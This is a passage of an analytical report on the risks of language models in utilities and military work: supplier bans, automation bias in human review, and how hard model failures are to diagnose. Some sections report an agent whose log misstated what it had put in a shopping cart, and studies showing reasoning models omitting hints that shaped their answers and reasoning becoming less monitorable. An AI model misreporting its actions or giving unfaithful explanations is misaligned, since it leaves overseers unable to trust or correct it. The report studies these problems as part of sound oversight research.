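Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and stop contractors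 from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

### What it took to remove Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Others were less prepared. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work is much easier to do before a ban. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

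The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, although it had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security and was fighting a war at the time. A likely reason is that Claude was part of larger systems such as Maven. Staff can switch chatbots easily, but when engineers replace a model inside a larger system, they have to review all the instructions, tools and tests they built around that model's behavior. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version of Claude before approving it for operations, so a competitor's model would presumably need the same testing.

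The 180 days ran out on 1 September. More than three weeks later, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story on myMotherLode, described the removal as still under way. The lawsuits may have slowed the work, or it may have been harder than planned. There doesn't seem to be a public account of how many systems contained Claude or how well their replacements work.

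Contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. Government lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation didn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon could still forbid that use by other means.

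The dispute also showed that a customer can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Lin found that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Engineers planning for a provider's failure would normally consider outages and bankruptcy, but might not consider an order from their own head of state.

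### A second supplier or a local copy

A second supplier helps protect against outages and bans, but it helps less with outages if both suppliers use the same cloud company. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If both rent servers from the same cloud company, and a tenth of each one's downtime comes from that company's failures, they will be down together for about four and a half hours. These figures are made up, but they show why a buyer should ask where each model runs.

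Keeping a second model on standby requires more than a second subscription. Engineers have to write and test separate instructions for each model, and repeat the work when either changes. They also have to use the standby regularly, or it will first be used for real work in an emergency. Even then, its answers may differ from the main model's as much as the models' choices differed in Payne's simulated crises.

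The other option is a local copy, which runs on the organisation's own computers. It keeps working when the provider's servers fail, and it doesn't change until someone replaces it. Claude Gov already had much of this protection, since Anthropic couldn't switch it off or alter it, but that didn't help when the customer's own government ordered the model's removal. A local copy also doesn't resolve the D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions, because the supplier can still refuse to provide a new one.

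A local copy needs expensive hardware and people who can run it. It may also be a weaker model, as KUKA found when it ran DeepSeek models on its own equipment. The operator avoids new mistakes in the provider's updates but also doesn't get the corrections automatically, so a known weakness stays until someone installs and tests a newer version. If hundreds of utilities download the same free model, their updates will no longer all arrive on the same day, but they will still share its errors.

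A small water company with two IT staff can't realistically maintain a standby model or run its own servers. But it can limit the jobs that depend on a model and make sure somebody still knows how to do each one by hand.

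## What human review catches and misses

Utilities and armed forces that use language models usually promise that a person will check the output before anyone acts on it. To stop a wrong recommendation, that person needs time, information that didn't come from the model, the skill to judge the recommendation, and the authority to refuse it. All of these tend to be limited when a mistake would do the most damage.

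### A storm and a deadline

Suppose a storm knocks out a transmission line. Its current shifts to a neighbouring line, which can take the extra load for 15 minutes before it overheats. The operator has 200 alarms on her screen, and a language model assistant recommends closing a breaker to bring in a third line. Checking this properly means running a study, which takes ten minutes that she also needs for phone calls. Her screens and the assistant use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor would give both the same wrong reading. She may have the skill to judge the recommendation, but she rarely gets to practise it because a storm this bad comes once in five years. She has the authority to refuse, but if she does and the line trips, she'll have to explain why she overruled a system the company paid for.

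AI can add to a human reviewer's workload. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when mentally overloaded.

In a military headquarters, reviewers are under pressure from deadlines and superiors. Suppose it's 2 a.m., orders are due at 4, and a model has drafted a 40-page plan. At two minutes a page, reading it once takes 80 minutes, which leaves 40 to check it against maps and unit reports. The major reviewing it knows the enemy's positions only from a summary by the same model. He can judge the route but not the fuel estimates. The general saw a draft at midnight and liked it, so rejecting the plan means telling him that the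 staff must start again with less than two hours left.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still in its infancy. GridOptions, one of the first tools in use, offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves operators in full control.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

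Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust.

Trusting an automated system too much and wrongly rejecting its output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The system's automatic tracking and identification failed, and the usual practice was to go with the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had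 correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. They gave an initial answer in each round. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

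When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how readily people deferred, not how often deferring misled them. Few people were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both knowledge questions right.

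Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original participants. In the easier rounds, people could see enough in the picture to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the civilians followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

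Training may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this added familiarity matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That figure is probably too high, because they counted anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as rejecting it, apparently including people whose answer already agreed. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four ninths of those rounds, or about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516 trials, roughly twice as many as it would if it excluded those in which the advice matched the first answer.

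### Checking what a language model wrote

The aircraft tests used a made-up algorithm, but some of the best evidence on language models comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and grade the results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger than the gap between these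 averages.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

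Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people checking a coding agent's work. The 36 participants each used the agent for six small Python tasks. In two of the tasks, its code contained an error that the automatic checks missed, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. An engineer checking a pump program is in much the same position, because code that compiles without errors can still be wrong.

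People were more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed half of the hidden errors in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the agent fail may not keep people careful for long.

An agent's own account of its work can also mislead the person checking it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people supervising a web-browsing agent. In one test, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as the agents work, because reviewing the output doesn't reliably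 catch errors.

Other results are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own, and the few studies that did find bias with experts like these had much weaker evidence of it.

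*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors who had help probably weren't copying its assessments. They could also examine the patient, which gave them information that didn't come from the chatbot.

People can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. Access to the model made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

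None of these experiments took place in a working control room or headquarters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real jobs.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a utility's assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer is good at her job. She flags 80% of the wrong ones, which is 8, and only 5% of the 990 right ones, which is 49.5 on average. The share of her flags that are real errors is

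$$\frac{8}{8 + 49.5} \approx 14\%$$

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from a language model, ten of which are wrong. Her work is valuable because it reduces the number of errors that get through from ten to two. But about six out of seven of her flags are false. If each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes about 19 hours, 16.5 of which are spent on recommendations that were fine.

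After a few months of this, she may stop flagging doubtful cases. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automated aids, and a reviewer could come to distrust her own suspicions in the same way. The second row below shows what might happen if she flagged only 50% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones. In the third row, she is as careful as she was at first, but the model she is checking is better.

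| Situation | Flags per 1,000 | Flags that are real errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer, 10 errors | about 58 | 14% | 2 |
| Weary reviewer, 10 errors | about 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Fresh reviewer, 1 error | about 51 | under 2% | 0.2 |

A manager who judged the tired reviewer by the share of her flags that marked real errors would think she had improved, even though she now misses more than twice as many errors.

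With the better model, she would catch a real error about once in 1,250 recommendations, and it's hard to stay alert for something that rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The utility would still benefit from the better model, because even if she stopped checking altogether, one error would get through instead of two.

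### Losing the skill to judge

An operator who writes two switching plans a week gets about 100 chances a year to practise. If an AI assistant writes the plans and she approves them, she may write one herself only when the assistant is down. A colleague who joined later may never have written one. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem with automation, which leaves people to supervise and to step in when it fails but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so.

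People who lose skill also become worse reviewers. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So an operator could spend years approving switching plans without getting better at spotting bad ones.

There is little direct evidence that language models cause such a decline in skill. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI generated all their code. This is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the effect among grid operators or staff officers who use language models. Regular practice by hand should slow any decline, but it takes some of the time that the model saves.

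### Review that works better

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer. Reviewers who did this every time would lose most of the time that AI saves them, but a rough estimate is often enough. If Calder's reviewer had worked out the Ashby relay's setting from the transformer's nameplate before he opened the study, the model's figure would have looked wrong at once. Participants in both aircraft tests answered before they saw any advice, so people who see a model's answer first may do worse than those participants did.

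Reviewers also need the raw data in a form they can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably fix this. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An intelligence analyst would therefore probably gain more from the officer's original sentence about the dock worker's cousin than from a paragraph on why the model believes the missiles are there.

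Even a carefully designed review screen may not make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A utility that judged the screen by its users' speed and confidence could wrongly conclude that it had improved their accuracy.

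Warnings on doubtful answers have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured light for each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Three other language models set the lights, so the lights could miss an error that all the models share. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of showing ChatGPT's general accuracy.

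Managers can also plant known errors among the real recommendations, provided software removes any the reviewer approves. Suppose they add 40 to the 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewer still flags 80% of wrong ones. She catches 32 planted errors and 8 real ones, so about 45% of her flags are correct instead of 14%. This makes her job less discouraging and lets managers estimate what share of errors she misses. With only 40 planted errors, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, and it applies only to the kinds of error they thought to plant.

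Planted errors also let managers give feedback quickly. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain some of the gain. People's alertness faded quickly after a visible failure, so a yearly exercise probably wouldn't be enough.

A reviewer also has to be able to reject a recommendation without being punished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, even a good reviewer's flags are false about six times out of seven. If her managers treat each false flag as a failure, she will learn to approve everything.

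## Why a failure is hard to diagnose

Some errors get past every reviewer, and engineers then have to find the cause before they can prevent the next one. They have managed this in ordinary software even when the fault was well hidden, as it was in an electricity control room in Ohio.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. It began with the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, which ran its grid with GE's XA/21 control-room system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

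Shortly after 14:14, the program that raised alarms stalled. FirstEnergy's system had no warning for a failure of the alarms. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Some of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid reading. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08. The alarms were still frozen, but the server's diagnostics indicated that everything was running, and the technicians didn't check with the operators.

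Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down. Neighbouring grid companies phoned to ask about the trouble, and FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because they had seen no alarms. The software fault contributed to the blackout, but The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the official investigators put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and overgrown trees.

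At first nobody knew why the alarms had stopped. A computer worm called Blaster had struck three days earlier, so some people suspected an attack. About six GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, read roughly a million lines of code. In a Florida laboratory, they fed alarms to the program while slowing parts of it down, and eventually made it crash in the same way.

After about eight weeks, they found a race condition, an error that appears only when the timing of two processes coincides in a particular way. A coding mistake allowed two processes to write to the same data at once. This was possible for only milliseconds, but on 14 August it happened, corrupting the data and sending the alarm program into an endless loop. OODA Loop (2004) credits an "intensive code audit" with the discovery, though the laboratory work seems to have mattered as much as reading the code.

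The engineers had records of when the alarms stopped, a way to repeat the crash, code that people could read, and a mistake in one identifiable place. Engineers investigating a language model may have none of these.

A model's wrong answer is hard to find in the records because it doesn't look like a fault. When a model gives the wrong pressure for a valve, the system keeps running and the log looks normal. Engineers may not start investigating until someone has acted on the answer, as at Ashby, where seven months passed before the relay tripped.

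### Sending the same request again

An engineer investigating a wrong answer would probably start by resending the request to the model. She might expect the same answer every time if she set the temperature to zero, which stops the software from choosing tokens at random.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that someone who reruns a prompt probably won't get the same answer. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

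The variation begins with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to such a huge number, so it disappears. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and may split up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. The tokens' scores then change very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, the model can choose the other one, and everything after it may change too.

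Thinking Machines found that a model can answer the same request differently depending on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work, but the calculations a model normally uses to answer don't depend on that order. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. But each user controls only her own request, and the number of other people using the server keeps changing. To repeat a wrong answer exactly, an engineer would need to know how busy the server was at that moment, which a cloud customer can't find out.

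Thinking Machines solved this problem by rewriting the calculations so that the additions for each request happen in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of this method. A utility that runs its own model might well accept that delay for important requests, but one that rents a model can use the method only if the provider offers it. Even with this method, a different chip or software version can change the result, so an exact replay needs the original setup.

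Without an exact replay, the engineer can repeat the request many times and count the errors. Suppose a dangerous answer appears in 8 runs out of 1,000, as "New York City" did. The chance that she sees it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - 0.992^{\,n}$$

With 100 runs, there would be a 45% chance of never seeing the failure. It would take about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

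Repeated runs also let her test a suspected cause. In Florida, GE's engineers changed the program's timing to see what would happen, and she can change the model's input in the same way. If the wrong pressure appears in 30 of 100 runs with an old manual in the input and in none of 100 without it, the manual almost certainly contributes to the error. She doesn't need to know how the model works internally to do this, and it is probably the most useful diagnostic method an operator has. But she needs the complete original input, and she can only test the causes she thinks of.

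### Six places to look

Suppose a gas company's assistant gives a relief valve's opening pressure as 9 bar when the correct figure is 6. The fault could be in any of six places, and the operator would see the same sentence in every case.

| Where the fault is | What might have happened | What the engineer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone typed 9 into the maintenance database | The database entry and its history |
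| Instructions | A new line in the supplier's prompt asks for maximum ratings | The instructions in use that day |
| Retrieved text | The search program fetched the manual for an older valve | The exact passages that the model received |
| Model | The right page was in the input, but the model misreported it | The whole input, the model's version and many repeat runs |
| Serving software | A server fault made the software pick the wrong token | The provider's records of its servers and updates |
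| Tool | A program that converts units returned the wrong number | The model's request to the tool and the tool's reply |

Several of these can also be wrong at once. If the search program fetched the old manual and the database contains the same mistake, correcting the database won't change the answer.

CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs. Those logs are enough to investigate most of the entries in the table only if "input" means everything the model received, including the instructions, the retrieved passages and the results returned by tools. With only the operator's question and the assistant's answer, the engineer would have to guess at the cause. She would also need the temperature and other settings, the model's exact version, and a record of who approved the answer and what they did next.

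Keeping the full record takes little storage. If the assistant handles 500 requests a day and each involves 20,000 tokens of text, the record comes to about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to keep less, because the full log would contain much of what an attacker would want to know about the plant.

### Three faults at once

A fault in the serving software can be hard to find, even for the company that built the model. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't open an investigation until late that month. The investigation found three separate faults.

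The first began on 5 August, when software started wrongly sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

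The second fault came from a bad setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a hidden compiler error that excluded the most probable token under certain conditions.

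The compiler error was especially hard to investigate because it came and went depending on which calculations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same request could work once and fail the next time. A fix from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding the error, and Anthropic removed that fix because its engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules also limited their access to users' conversations, so they often couldn't examine the answers people complained about. They could never reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution.

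All three faults were in the software and settings around Claude, so an engineer who read every number inside the model would have found nothing wrong with it.

Customers had much less information. Anthropic announced on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. A utility that received a strange answer in August could have spent the weeks until then checking its own manuals and databases.

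Anthropic's account shows that three faults with different causes can look like one vague decline, so it is risky to stop looking after finding the first. The account is unusually frank, and the company had reasons to publish it, since users suspected it of deliberately serving a worse model to save money. It doesn't show how often such faults happen elsewhere.

### When several agents share the work

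The cause of a failure is harder to find when several agents work on a task. Suppose one agent reads a division's orders, a second collects road data, a third calculates march times and a fourth writes the plan. The plan sends the column over a bridge that is down. The second agent used an old map, but the third ignored a report about the bridge.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a way to decide which error counts. Take the record of a failed task and imagine replacing one action with a correct one, with later steps adjusted to follow from it. If the task would then have succeeded, the original action was a "decisive error". In symbols, the decisive errors in a record $\tau$ are

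$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}$$

where $i$ is the agent, $t$ is the step, $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the record with that action corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success. If there are several, the earliest one gets the blame.

By this rule, the old map is the cause of the mistake about the bridge. That is reasonable, but the headquarters may find it more useful to know that the agent ignored a report about the bridge, because maps will always go out of date and the agent may ignore the next report too.

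Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on difficult questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, finding the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers and had to settle some disagreements by discussion.

The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The models read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half they thought contained the error. At best, they named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the longer records from Magentic-One, a carefully built system, the best score for naming the right step was under 9%.

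Newer models do better but still miss the right step most of the time. *ReCast* (2026) reports results for the step-by-step method using Qwen3.5-27B, a recent mid-sized model. The method found the right step in 32% of the failures from automatically generated systems and 17% of those from the hand-built system. On TraceElephant, a newer collection, it scored 26% and 19%.

Specialised methods have also improved, but they are still better at naming the agent at fault than the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a method that follows errors as they spread from one agent to another. It was the best of those tested at finding the step, but on some of the longer records it was worse at naming the agent, perhaps because it misses failures that don't spread in the way it was designed to track. Every method in the comparison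 was much better at naming the agent than the step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one record, so a method can name the right agent while pointing to the wrong action.

An answer that misses the error by a few steps can still help an investigator, for example by narrowing the search from 100 steps to seven. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026) both also score such answers. However, *DeFA* notes that some failures in another recent collection have more than one acceptable answer. GE's engineers could be confident that they had found the mistake, but there may be no single mistake to find when several agents have each made a poor decision.

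None of these collections comes from a control room or headquarters. They are also more complete than many operators' records would be, because the researchers ran or collected the systems to study them.

### Asking the model why

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what determined that answer. An engineer can ask the model for its reasons, or read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, but both are output like any other text the model produces.

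A model's explanation of its answer can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

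Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an engineer can't assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

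These are old models and the hints were artificial, but it isn't clear that the problem has gone away. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, meaning that someone reading it is less likely to spot a problem.

The written reasoning is still worth keeping. If it contains the sentence "the old manual gives 9 bar", the engineer knows where to look first, and she can remove the manual to test whether it caused the failure. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the manual, she still can't rule it out. The log of an agent's tool calls is much more reliable evidence, because ordinary software writes it, not the model. In the smart-home tests, the log showed that GPT-5-mini had set the status of a plug to "online", regardless of the reasons the model gave.

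### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the billions of numbers in a model do. They look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to ideas a person would recognise, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, which didn't match what the network had done.

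The same study offers a partial explanation of some hallucinations. One pattern of activity in the model leads it to decline questions it can't answer, and another, which responds to familiar names, suppresses the first. When the researchers artificially activated the "familiar" pattern for an invented person, the model answered that he played chess. Something similar might happen with a valve whose name appears often in the training text but whose relief pressure doesn't. The name would activate the "familiar" pattern, and the model would produce a number instead of declining to answer.

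Nobody could count on getting a diagnosis that satisfying. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It captured only part of the calculation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work. An assistant in a control room may receive 20,000 tokens of manuals and logs with a single question. The tools have had more than a year to improve since then, but explaining how a model handles a type of question is still different from explaining a particular wrong answer.

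CISA and its partners encourage operators to explore explainability tools, which are meant to make individual AI decisions understandable, but call it "an open question" whether these would be adequate for OT. They note that the tools are designed for model developers. When nobody can explain a decision, they say, operators can expect problems such as longer recovery times and more complicated troubleshooting. The operator may also be unable to give auditors a record of how an AI system reached its decisions, even if a regulator requires one.

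### Who holds the evidence

Even when the evidence exists, it may be spread across organisations that can't or won't share it. A utility has the operator's question and its own manuals. The software supplier has the instructions given to the model and perhaps the retrieved passages. The cloud company knows which server answered, and the developer has the model. Each can rule out some causes, but can't find the fault alone if it lies in a part of the system that another organisation controls.

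The supplier and the customer may also have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. The supplier would rather find a mistake in the customer's data, and the customer would rather find one in the supplier's product. In 2003, GE, FirstEnergy and outside consultants investigated together, which made it harder for either company to settle on the answer that suited it. Outside consultants could do the same for a language model only if the contracts gave them access to everyone's records.

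When a model on a classified network misreads a report, analysts may not be allowed to show that report to the developer. They could send an invented report with the same structure and no classified information, but models are sensitive to wording, so the substitute might not reproduce the error.

Keeping track of versions is a more ordinary problem. To diagnose a fault that comes to light seven months later, the engineer has to know which version produced the answer and still have access to it. If the provider has retired that version, she can test its successor, but a correct answer from the successor doesn't rule out the old version as the cause.

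An operator can deal with some of this in advance by using a dated version of the model and storing its own full copy of each input and output, but it can't make the cloud company record how busy every server was.

### Ordinary systems are opaque too

Many engineers would object that this standard is too high, because large conventional systems are also hard to understand. XA/21 contained about four million lines of code, and GE told The Register that it had run for more than three million hours without anyone seeing the bug. A GE manager, Mike Unum, doubted that more testing would have revealed the bug, and said of software in general that "you may never find the problem".

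If a system runs for three million hours without a particular failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than about once per million hours. More than 100 utilities used XA/21, and 100 control rooms together run for 876,000 hours a year. The three-million-hour record was therefore still compatible with the same failure happening somewhere almost every year.

FirstEnergy couldn't have diagnosed the fault by itself either. Its alarm program had failed before, but the task force reports that the company's technicians didn't recognise this failure and didn't know how to correct it. They didn't establish that the whole system needed a complete restart until a call with GE late that evening. Utilities have for decades depended on their suppliers to explain failures.

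The objection is also largely right that engineers can test what a model does without reading its numbers. The engineer who removed the old manual and repeated her request learned something important without looking inside the model, and Anthropic found its three faults by ordinary debugging. In some ways a model is easier to test than a person. Engineers can't ask a control-room operator the same question 10,000 times overnight with one word changed, and people are often wrong about their own reasons too.

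The argument is weaker when the fault is in the model itself. Once GE's engineers had found the race condition, they could explain why the alarms had stopped that afternoon and what would make them stop again. An engineer who finds by testing that a model gives the wrong pressure for one make of valve still doesn't know why, and she has to test the other makes in her plant to find out whether it is wrong about those too.

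## Why a diagnosed failure is hard to fix

Suppose the gas company's engineer has worked out why the assistant gives a relief valve's opening pressure as 9 bar instead of 6. She has repeated the request with different documents, and the model often answers 9 even when its input includes the right page. The likely reason is that an older version of the valve, which did open at 9 bar, appears often in the training text.

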